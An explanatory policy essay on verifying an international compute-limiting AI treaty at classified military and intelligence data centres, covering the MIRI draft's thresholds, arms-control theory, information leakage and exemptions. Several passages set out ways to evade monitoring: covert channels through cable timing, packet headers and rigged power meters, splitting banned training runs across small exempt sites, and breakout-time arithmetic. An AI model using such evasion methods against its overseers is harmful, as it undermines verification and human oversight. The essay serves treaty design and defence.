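# Verifying an AI treaty at military and intelligence data centres without exposing their secrets

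## Why an AI treaty would reach military and intelligence data centres

In arms control, verification is how one state checks that another is keeping to an agreement. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the verification would happen at data centres, because the most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Some large data centres belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose work is secret by law. The state or agency that runs such a site is the host, and the state or international body that wants assurance is the inspecting side. The host would have to show the inspecting side that no prohibited AI work is happening at the site, without revealing what the site is used for.

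### Why proposed limits count computation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes the parameters. It includes a long first run on huge quantities of text (pre-training) and later adjustments (post-training). Post-training includes fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Inference is running a finished model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question.

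Both activities consist of arithmetic, usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on non-integer numbers, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Computing capacity is measured by speed, commonly against Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity from any manufacturer's chips. A single H100 running at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

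Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would prefer a treaty that limits what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is the available proxy for those abilities, because engineers can estimate it in advance and it depends on chips that governments can trace through a narrow supply chain.

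Computation becomes a less useful proxy for ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same ability would take a ninth of the computation, so a limit that was safe at the start would have to be lowered, and monitoring would have to cover smaller chip clusters. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

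### The MIRI draft and its size rule

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their November 2025 draft is accordingly strict. It is a useful reference case because it sets numerical limits, which the drafters call best guesses, and has a clause on sensitive sites. The United States and China would lead the arrangement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the checks.

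| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring; approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared location and continuous monitoring |

The ban starts below the frontier of its day: by the drafters' figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. In the middle band, US and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve a run in writing before it begins. (One line of the commentary speaks of reporting without approval, but the article itself is explicit.)

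The cluster rule supports the training limits. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed in a faster 8-bit format would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the bottom of the supervised band, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. Anything larger is a covered cluster, whether its chips share a location, have fast links between them, or work together over a network. Each state would have 120 days to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

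This definition depends on whether the chips could run or train AI, regardless of ownership or purpose. The draft's list of examples includes "every supercomputer". Scher and colleagues explain that the test has to be what the chips could do, because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

A classified site can be far above the treaty's threshold. Venado, a machine at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and moved to a classified network in 2025, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the laboratory. If each chip counts as one H100, Venado has 160 times the threshold capacity. On the drafters' assumptions about speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

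El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is larger. It has 44,544 processors (Live Science) with a combined peak speed of 2.79 exaflops (quintillion operations a second) in the high-precision arithmetic that physicists use. That speed alone equals about 2,800 H100s, and El Capitan's chips run faster in AI formats. When the machine took first place in the world rankings, NNSA (2024) explained that its official purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without explosive tests.

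An exemption for military sites would thus leave machines outside the treaty that could break its central limit within a week. A cheating government would also know where to put its project. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments recognised the stakes. They also doubt that outside intelligence would find all such facilities. They estimate that intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the prospects are unclear at 1,000. An undeclared copy of Venado would fall between these two sizes.

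### The clause on sensitive sites

Article VII of the draft covers checks on how chips are used, and an intelligence agency would object to nearly every method it lists. These include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls on the chips themselves, declarations of what the chips are running, and reruns of declared work to verify the declarations.

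Paragraph 5 addresses that objection by having the Technical Body vary its approach from cluster to cluster, according to how likely the cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive facilities might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security rules for those who do enter. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that their machines may serve "purposes that have nothing to do with AI". They still insist on verification that no dangerous AI activity takes place there, and concede that other states may find the different treatment unfair.

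So paragraph 5 changes the method of proof but keeps the duty to prove. Paragraph 3 enforces that duty by requiring the chips to be switched off if the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance. Inspectors or approved equipment must then confirm that the chips stay off. This would be drastic for a laboratory that certifies nuclear warheads by simulation. The draft does not specify which automated checks would be good enough to avoid a shutdown. Scher and colleagues leave that to the Technical Body and to future engineering.

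### What protects a classified computer

Practice differs between countries, but the American arrangements show roughly what an inspector would encounter. Classified networks are separate from the public internet. Encryption devices protect data sent between a network's sites, and data moving between classified and unclassified networks passes through a controlled gateway, which may allow traffic in only one direction. The US War Department (formerly the Department of Defense) grades its computing environments by "impact level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information (Fortune, 2026), and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified work.

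The rooms themselves are another barrier. Soundproofing keeps conversations in, and metal shielding and power-line filters hold back the faint emissions that an eavesdropper could use to work out what a computer is processing. Staff leave their phones outside. A storage device that has been connected to a classified system normally becomes classified itself and stays inside the security system from then on.

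Staff also need a security clearance, which follows a background investigation and which governments seldom give to foreigners. Even fully trusted staff may see only the secrets their job requires. Agencies apply this need-to-know rule by dividing their secrets into compartments. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes a former CIA analyst's example of an Iraq specialist, who has no need to read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. An inspector from a rival state would have no clearance and, in the host's view, no need to know, and would bring instruments that the host has good reason to suspect.

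These rules also shape how agencies use AI. According to German, the usual method keeps secret documents in a restricted library beside the model. When an analyst asks a question, software fetches the passages that the analyst is allowed to see, the model uses them to write an answer, and the system can then erase the exchange. The parameters never change, so this is strictly inference. Training on the same documents would store traces of them in the parameters. Any user of the model might then extract them, which the same former analyst says would defeat compartmentalization.

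An outside party can keep some watch over activity in a classified environment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in which the company runs its own safety software, has engineers with security clearances involved, and expects to be able to verify independently that the department respects certain limits on use. This is only a partial precedent for a treaty, because the observers work for a supplier that the host chose and the host has cleared them.

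### AI at classified sites in 2026

MIRI's caution that military computers may have nothing to do with AI is now a poor starting assumption for the United States, though it was reasonable when published. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, based on records Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks.

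A broader set of agreements followed on 1 May 2026. The War Department announcement lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven that day. The companies are to supply AI for Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Such networks are used for mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, a Reuters report in Kyiv Post.

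Anthropic is missing from the list because the department rejected the contract terms it had insisted on, which barred mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. Its models were already running on classified systems, and the department had to replace them. The Pentagon's research chief told reporters that about 90 per cent of the replacement was complete by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

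Less is public about the intelligence agencies. Breaking Defense (2026) cited reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos model before its public release. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Nearly all of this is inference, which the MIRI draft permits on existing models. The draft bases that permission on a judgement from August 2025, when it was not obvious that models of the time could advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. It accepts that more capable models would require controls on inference too, with more invasive checks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a negotiator today could not assume that proof of "no large training" would be enough.

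Training on secrets is at an earlier stage, though the intention is public. In 2024 the Livermore laboratory listed "intelligent AI assistants trained on classified data" among the planned uses of El Capitan (LLNL 2024). In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. The source was a defence official speaking on background, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Trials with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, were to come first (The Decoder, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). It is not publicly known whether any training on classified data has begun under this plan.

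The nuclear laboratories have made the most publicly known progress towards training AI on classified data. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, an NNSA programme director says the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype for this purpose. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares the copy's parameters, but not the data, with the other sites. Software then averages the parameters into one model for the next round of training. The article gives no indication that the prototype used classified data.

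Slides by Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, give enough detail to place this work on the MIRI scale. The largest completed run trained a 70-billion-parameter model on two passes through 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific papers, which took 38 hours on 64 chips of the type used in El Capitan. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires a report. A model of that size could be trained on about 24 billion tokens before reaching that threshold, whereas Sandia's first set of in-house data held about 150 million.

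Modest fine-tuning on secret material would therefore be lawful under the draft and need no approval. The machines would still be covered clusters, and the host would have to show that its runs stayed small, including any split across several laboratories. Larger runs would conflict more sharply with secrecy, because between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP the draft requires all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. Scher and colleagues foresee that some of the data may be classified and call for access logs and safeguards against disclosure, but inspectors would still see the data, and paragraph 5 of Article VII does not lift the requirement.

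El Capitan also shows why a host could not just move its AI work to a separate building. The draft asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, so that inspectors have less to sort through. But each of El Capitan's processors combines an ordinary processor and a graphics processor in one package, and the same hardware can both simulate warheads and train language models. At such a site, inspectors have to distinguish the two kinds of work on a shared machine, and the work they have no right to see is among the host's most closely guarded secrets.

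### China, and the politics of a treaty

All of this evidence is American, but the agreement would bind China equally. The Chinese military has long experience with large computers. Its National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which topped the world supercomputer rankings in 2010 and from 2013, respectively. But machines that old are a poor guide to how many AI chips the Chinese armed forces have today or how they use them, so negotiators could not assume that China follows the American pattern.

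No treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency. The debate about slowing AI has grown louder since, but American military policy is moving the other way. The War Department presents its agreements with the eight companies as a step towards an "AI-first fighting force".

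## What inspection could reveal, and how to measure it

A military that let inspectors into its data centres would have to assume that its main rival would see whatever the inspectors found. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and Scher and colleagues specify that the Coalition Technical Body would give both countries' efforts its unfiltered monitoring data and inspection results. The host's concern is collateral information, meaning anything the inspecting side learns beyond whether the host complies.

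### The secrets of a classified data centre

| Secret | Checks that could expose it | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | Reruns of declared work; review of training code and data | Weapon designs, intelligence sources, methods of analysis |
| Purpose and customer of the work | Declarations of what the chips are running; records of network traffic | Knowledge of what the host is working on, and for whom |
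| Total capacity and bottlenecks | Chip registers; power and heat measurements; maps of the network | Estimates of how fast the host could expand its computing in a war |
| Working rhythm | Continuous power or traffic readings; frequent reports | Warning of a coming operation |
| Physical layout and weak points | Visits; cameras; building plans | Planning of sabotage or attack |
| Openings for planted devices | Visits; installation and repair of monitoring equipment | Spying that continues after the inspectors leave |

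Few checks require access to the data and code, but a host would find those the hardest to accept. To rerun a piece of declared work, an inspector needs the program, its inputs and the recorded result, and the inputs to a warhead simulation, for example, include a description of the warhead.

The purpose of the work can leak even if the content stays hidden. Encryption hides a message's contents, but a device on the cable can still record when messages pass, how large they are and where they go. For example, regular traffic between a data centre and a submarine command would identify the customer.

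Computing capacity is sensitive because it has become a military resource. Daley's essay on what arms control can teach AI verification, *Proving the Negative* (2026), notes that monitoring could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Even records of idle or broken chips can indicate, through patterns of outages, how reliable the state's machines are.

The pattern of a site's activity over time may be the least obvious secret on the list. Suppose an intelligence agency's data centre normally draws 20 megawatts at night, and for one week it draws 30. The inspecting side would not know which images or intercepts the machines were processing, but it might guess that an operation was near. Hourly power readings could reveal the change in time for that side to act, whereas an annual report could not.

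Physical access creates a different risk, because a visitor can leave something behind. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how an attacker can walk into a commercial building where American and Chinese companies both rent space, then plant a spying device or alter the hardware. Governments take even proximity seriously. In 2024, fear of Chinese surveillance led the US government to close a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. Inspectors at a classified site would have escorts, but they would also have a legitimate reason to install equipment.

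A planted device needs a way to send out what it collects. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) identify several routes through a monitored cable: small variations in the physical signal, the timing of messages, and data hidden in the headers that network equipment uses to handle each message. They are concerned that a host could use these routes to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but a device planted by the inspecting side could use them too.

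Matching each secret to a check understates the problem, because a treaty would probably use many checks together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups more than 20 verification mechanisms into six layers. Daley warns that a rival could combine even narrow compliance data with satellite images, hiring patterns, publications and supply-chain movements to work out development schedules. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the host has to judge now what a future system might infer.

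### Why arms control is rare

Military secrecy has obstructed arms control for a century, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory around it. Two rivals could save money by agreeing to limits that left the balance of power unchanged, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspections needed to verify such limits would also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

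Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. A deal rewards the first state for restraint, and it loses the reward if it cheats and the other side finds out. Restraint is worthwhile when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is the surplus from the deal that is available as a reward. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts outcomes one period later. The right-hand side is the expected net gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater loses the reward if it succeeds and its new strength becomes known,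 or if it fails and monitoring catches it.

Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is the smallest τ that satisfies the inequality. It rises if cheating works faster or brings a bigger advantage. Both are plausible for advanced AI. A machine like Venado could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within days, and Daley thinks a large enough lead might give a lasting, decisive advantage.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on openness. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the monitoring state's own intelligence cannot meet the transparency requirement, a deal is possible only when the least openness that deters cheating is no greater than the most openness that is safe. For example, if deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection and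 the host can safely allow access that gives 80 per cent, any level of access from 60 to 80 per cent will work. If the host can safely allow only 40 per cent, no level of access meets both requirements.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could allow as much inspection as necessary without risk. Any technique that removes collateral information from a check therefore makes agreement more likely, even if it does not improve detection.

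Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor them. Limits on aircraft and troops would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have exposed its weakness. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. An agency with fewer working AI chips than its rivals suppose would have the same reason to refuse a chip count, even if it had never broken a rule.

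Cold War negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors would see. The second round produced a narrower arrangement for missile production, giving inspectors access to one plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged that the arrangement gave enough assurance, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987.

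Coe and Vaynman's theory simplifies the politics of arms control. Earlier scholars thought domestic opposition was the main obstacle, but Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents have influence only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic events a larger role, since leadership changes and social unrest can create uncertainty that makes agreement possible. The model also leaves out false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate would not change the results. The rate would matter to the host of a classified site, because each false alarm could lead to a more intrusive inspection.

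### Espionage during the Iraq inspections

The best-known evidence that such fears are reasonable comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, had to verify that Iraq was giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

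The sites that inspectors needed to see for disarmament were also important to Saddam's survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they asked for would endanger the regime.

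Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the war. Their suspicion had some basis. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until after Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Iraq could have refused an inspection because it was hiding weapons or because it justifiably feared spies, and outsiders had no reliable way to tell which. They would face the same ambiguity if a military turned inspectors away from a data centre.

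In principle, a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether the host complied would remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy. But UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, was also supposed to be neutral, and US intelligence used it to spy on the Iraqi government. A future host would have reason to distrust a similar arrangement.

### Separating the answer from everything else

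How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies with both civilian and military uses make arms control harder through their effect on information. This effect depends on how easy it is to distinguish the prohibited use from permitted ones, and how closely the technology is integrated with other valuable activity. If uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely, and if integration is high, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets.

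Missiles in fixed silos are the easy case because they are large, stay in one place and resemble little else. Biological weapons are a hard case. Daley, who makes the same comparison, notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it is full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. They are industrial installations that use a great deal of power, but one cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. El Capitan is close to the hard case because it can do both weapons and AI work.

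Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which examines technologies such as small satellites and AI, finds that better monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the information that proves compliance can have other uses. The host therefore needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over the information collected. A promise that inspectors will ignore irrelevant secrets does not give the host that control, because nobody can check what inspectors remember or whom they tell.

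Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can examine a program byte by byte and confirm that it retains and transmits only what the task requires, which is impossible with a human being. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside protected hardware, reads private records and gives the outside party only true or false answers. Harack doubts that today's commercial versions of such hardware would keep their secrets from a determined major power.

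Daley explains why negotiators cannot leave this problem until later. The essay's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. The host fears what its rival might infer from the data it provides, so it restricts that data, which leaves the rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more fearful. AI speeds up this loop. Better analysis restores some of the rival's ability to detect cheating, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the host restricts access further, and a better monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

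To slow the loop, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, which means that the answer about compliance must be technically and institutionally separable from everything else. The host must also be able to verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. In practice, the body running the system would state in advance what each mechanism could reveal and to what kind of adversary. It would then test for leaks, including those that appear only after many repeated questions or when someone combines several sources, and limit how long anyone could keep the data.

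There is little experimental support for this so far. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show filterability for a whole treaty regime facing a hostile state. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of advanced computing could meet the requirement against such a state. Filterability also covers only the channels the treaty creates, and each side's intelligence services would keep collecting from other sources.

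### Counting leaked information in bits

Information theory offers a way to put numbers on leakage. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less, because the listener already had a good idea of it. If the chance of "no" is p, the average information in each answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a sealed monitor reports once a day whether a site complied, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the report is "no". A "no" carries 6.6 bits, while a "yes" carries only about 0.014. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.081 bits a day, or at most about 30 bits a year. The total is lower if the "no" days tend to come in runs, because each report is then partly predictable from the one before.

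If a power meter replaced the monitor and sent a 10-bit reading every hour, enough to distinguish 1,024 levels of power, its readings could carry up to 87,600 bits over the 8,760 hours in a year. That is roughly 3,000 times as much as the daily report. The true figure would be smaller, because power use in one hour resembles power use in the next. Rounding the readings to eight levels and sending them once a day would cut the maximum to 1,095 bits a year.

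Every useful check leaks some information, because its answer is itself information. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which is about proving that a person, not a machine, wrote a text, derives a lower limit on leakage for checks of this general kind. If honest and dishonest claims are equally likely, a check that accepts every honest claim and 5.8 per cent of dishonest ones must reveal at least 0.81 bits per decision. A plain accept-or-reject answer reveals one bit, which is close to that minimum.

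The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on what a sabotaged monitor could leak. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long. A rigged power meter could hide one in the digits of 26 hourly readings. A rigged yes/no monitor would need almost nine years to leak the same key if it kept "no" answers to 1 per cent to avoid suspicion. Neither could feasibly leak a large AI model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, comes to more than a trillion bits, which would take the power meter nearly 13 million years.

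### Why bits do not measure harm

A bit count limits how much information can pass through a channel, but does not measure its value. A 256-bit encryption key could open an entire archive, while 87,600 bits of random fluctuation in a cooling system would be useless. A single bit could matter more than either if a rival could learn from it that a command centre's computers had just become unusually busy.

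The value of an answer also depends on the question. Twenty true/false answers are only 20 bits, but answers to well-chosen questions could identify one possibility out of about a million. If the inspecting side could choose its questions freely, it could narrow down a secret from true/false answers alone.

A proof can give away a secret through the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to prove that a hidden system meets a published specification without the proof itself revealing anything about the system. It warns that a specification could be so detailed that only one possible system fits it, so anyone able to check the proof could reconstruct the secret. How to write specifications that avoid this remains an open problem. A treaty rule tailored to one unusual military machine could describe that machine to everyone who read the rule.

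Releasing the same data later can do less harm. A year of hourly power readings contains the same number of bits whether the host releases them immediately or twelve months later, but the later release gives no warning of an operation that is already over. It would also come too late to stop a prohibited training run.

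## Which sites get special treatment, and on what terms

A treaty could accommodate military secrecy by giving some sites easier terms than others. The possible terms range from full exemption, through lighter checks, to removing a site's AI chips. The risk of a generous rule to the inspecting side depends mainly on how fast an unwatched site could finish a banned training run.

### Breakout time

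In arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to get from the decision to cheat to the prohibited result. Here the result is a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit. The time in seconds is

t = C / (N × R × u)

C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, R is the top speed of one chip, and u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that u is 50 per cent, so each chip contributes about 9.9 × 10^14.

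| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP (reporting begins) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

A host could not halve its count by computing in 8-bit numbers, because the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Real runs would take somewhat longer, since machines fail and engineers need trial runs.

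These times make occasional visits a weak check on a large site. With 1,000 chips, a host could start and finish a banned run between fortnightly inspections. Inspectors might find traces later, and that risk could deter some hosts, but by then the model would exist and the host could have copied it elsewhere.

### Full exemption and its nuclear precedents

Under a full exemption, the host would declare nothing, or at most tell the treaty body that a site exists. A cheater could then train a model of any size its chips allowed, and could send more chips to the site. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on verification hardware, warn that a state might let some of its chips "go missing" and divert them to a secret data centre, while plausibly denying involvement. With an exempt site, the state would not need to pretend the chips were lost, because tracking would end once they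 entered the site.

Nuclear agreements contain exclusions for military activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States as a nuclear power and does not require it to accept safeguards, but the United States accepted them voluntarily. Its agreement covers nuclear material at all facilities except those "with direct national security significance".

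The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to check. The US government decides what goes on the list and can remove a facility later. It must normally give advance notice of the removal, including the date and the quantity and composition of the nuclear material there, but in exceptional circumstances it can remove a facility without advance notice. A later Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access, has a similar exclusion. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis for the Senate, mentions a side arrangement that sets out "particular, but not all" of the measures the United States would use to protect its secrets.

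This exclusion does little harm to the NPT, because the treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons anyway. But an AI treaty would ban large training runs at military and civilian sites alike, and the same wording would keep inspectors out of the sites where governments have the most reason to cheat.

A closer parallel is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for states that have given up nuclear weapons. *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, a training course from the US national laboratory PNNL, covers it under "non-application". The paragraph lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The state must first assure the IAEA that this use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will make weapons from the material while it is outside safeguards. The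 state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, on how long or in what circumstances the material will stay outside safeguards. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, and safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but this agreement may not involve approval or "classified knowledge of the military activity".

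Under an AI version, a country might give notice that 1,000 chips are leaving monitoring for a month of secret military work, and promise not to use them for large training runs. The inspecting side would know the number of chips, their type and the dates. In that month the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the banned amount. Accounting afterwards would also be harder than with nuclear material, because a chip that trained a banned model comes back unchanged, while uranium used in a bomb is missing from the inspectors' count.

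States are only now testing the clause. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. In June, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the IAEA's board that talks on an arrangement were continuing (*Agenda item 11*, 2026). South Korea has since given notice that it wants its own talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

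Australia's plan has already caused a dispute over what the clause permits. A paper the IAEA circulated in 2025 objects that AUKUS would transfer weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards, and could damage the credibility of the whole system. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, replied for the partners that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the IAEA could still meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. The partners were still answering critics at the board in September, as the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026) records. Negotiators of an AI treaty could expect similar arguments if they left the details of any exclusion for later.

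### Exemption below a size limit

A narrower exemption would cover only sites too small to do much harm. The MIRI draft already exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from declaration. A cheater with a cluster that size would need two years to reach the amount of training compute that the treaty bans. Raising the limit to 1,000 chips would exempt many more classified sites, but it would cut that time to 12 days.

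Several exempt sites might also work together. Twenty-five rooms of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the links between them did not slow the work. The draft would count such linked rooms as one cluster and forbid states from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but those rules help only if somebody detects the connection between the sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a ban on large runs would push cheaters to spread training across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They conclude that a treaty may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

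The IAEA's model agreement deals with the same problem through a national cap. A state can ask to exempt small amounts of material, but its exempt plutonium and enriched uranium together may not exceed one kilogram, with the uranium weighted by enrichment. A national cap on exempt chips would stop a host from getting around the limit by adding exempt rooms. But if those chips must take at least a year to perform 10^24 FLOP, the cap could be only about 32 H100-equivalents, which would make little difference to a military with thousands of chips.

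Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a site was below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that as the facilities that matter get smaller, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Like Scher and colleagues, they consider detection less certain below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

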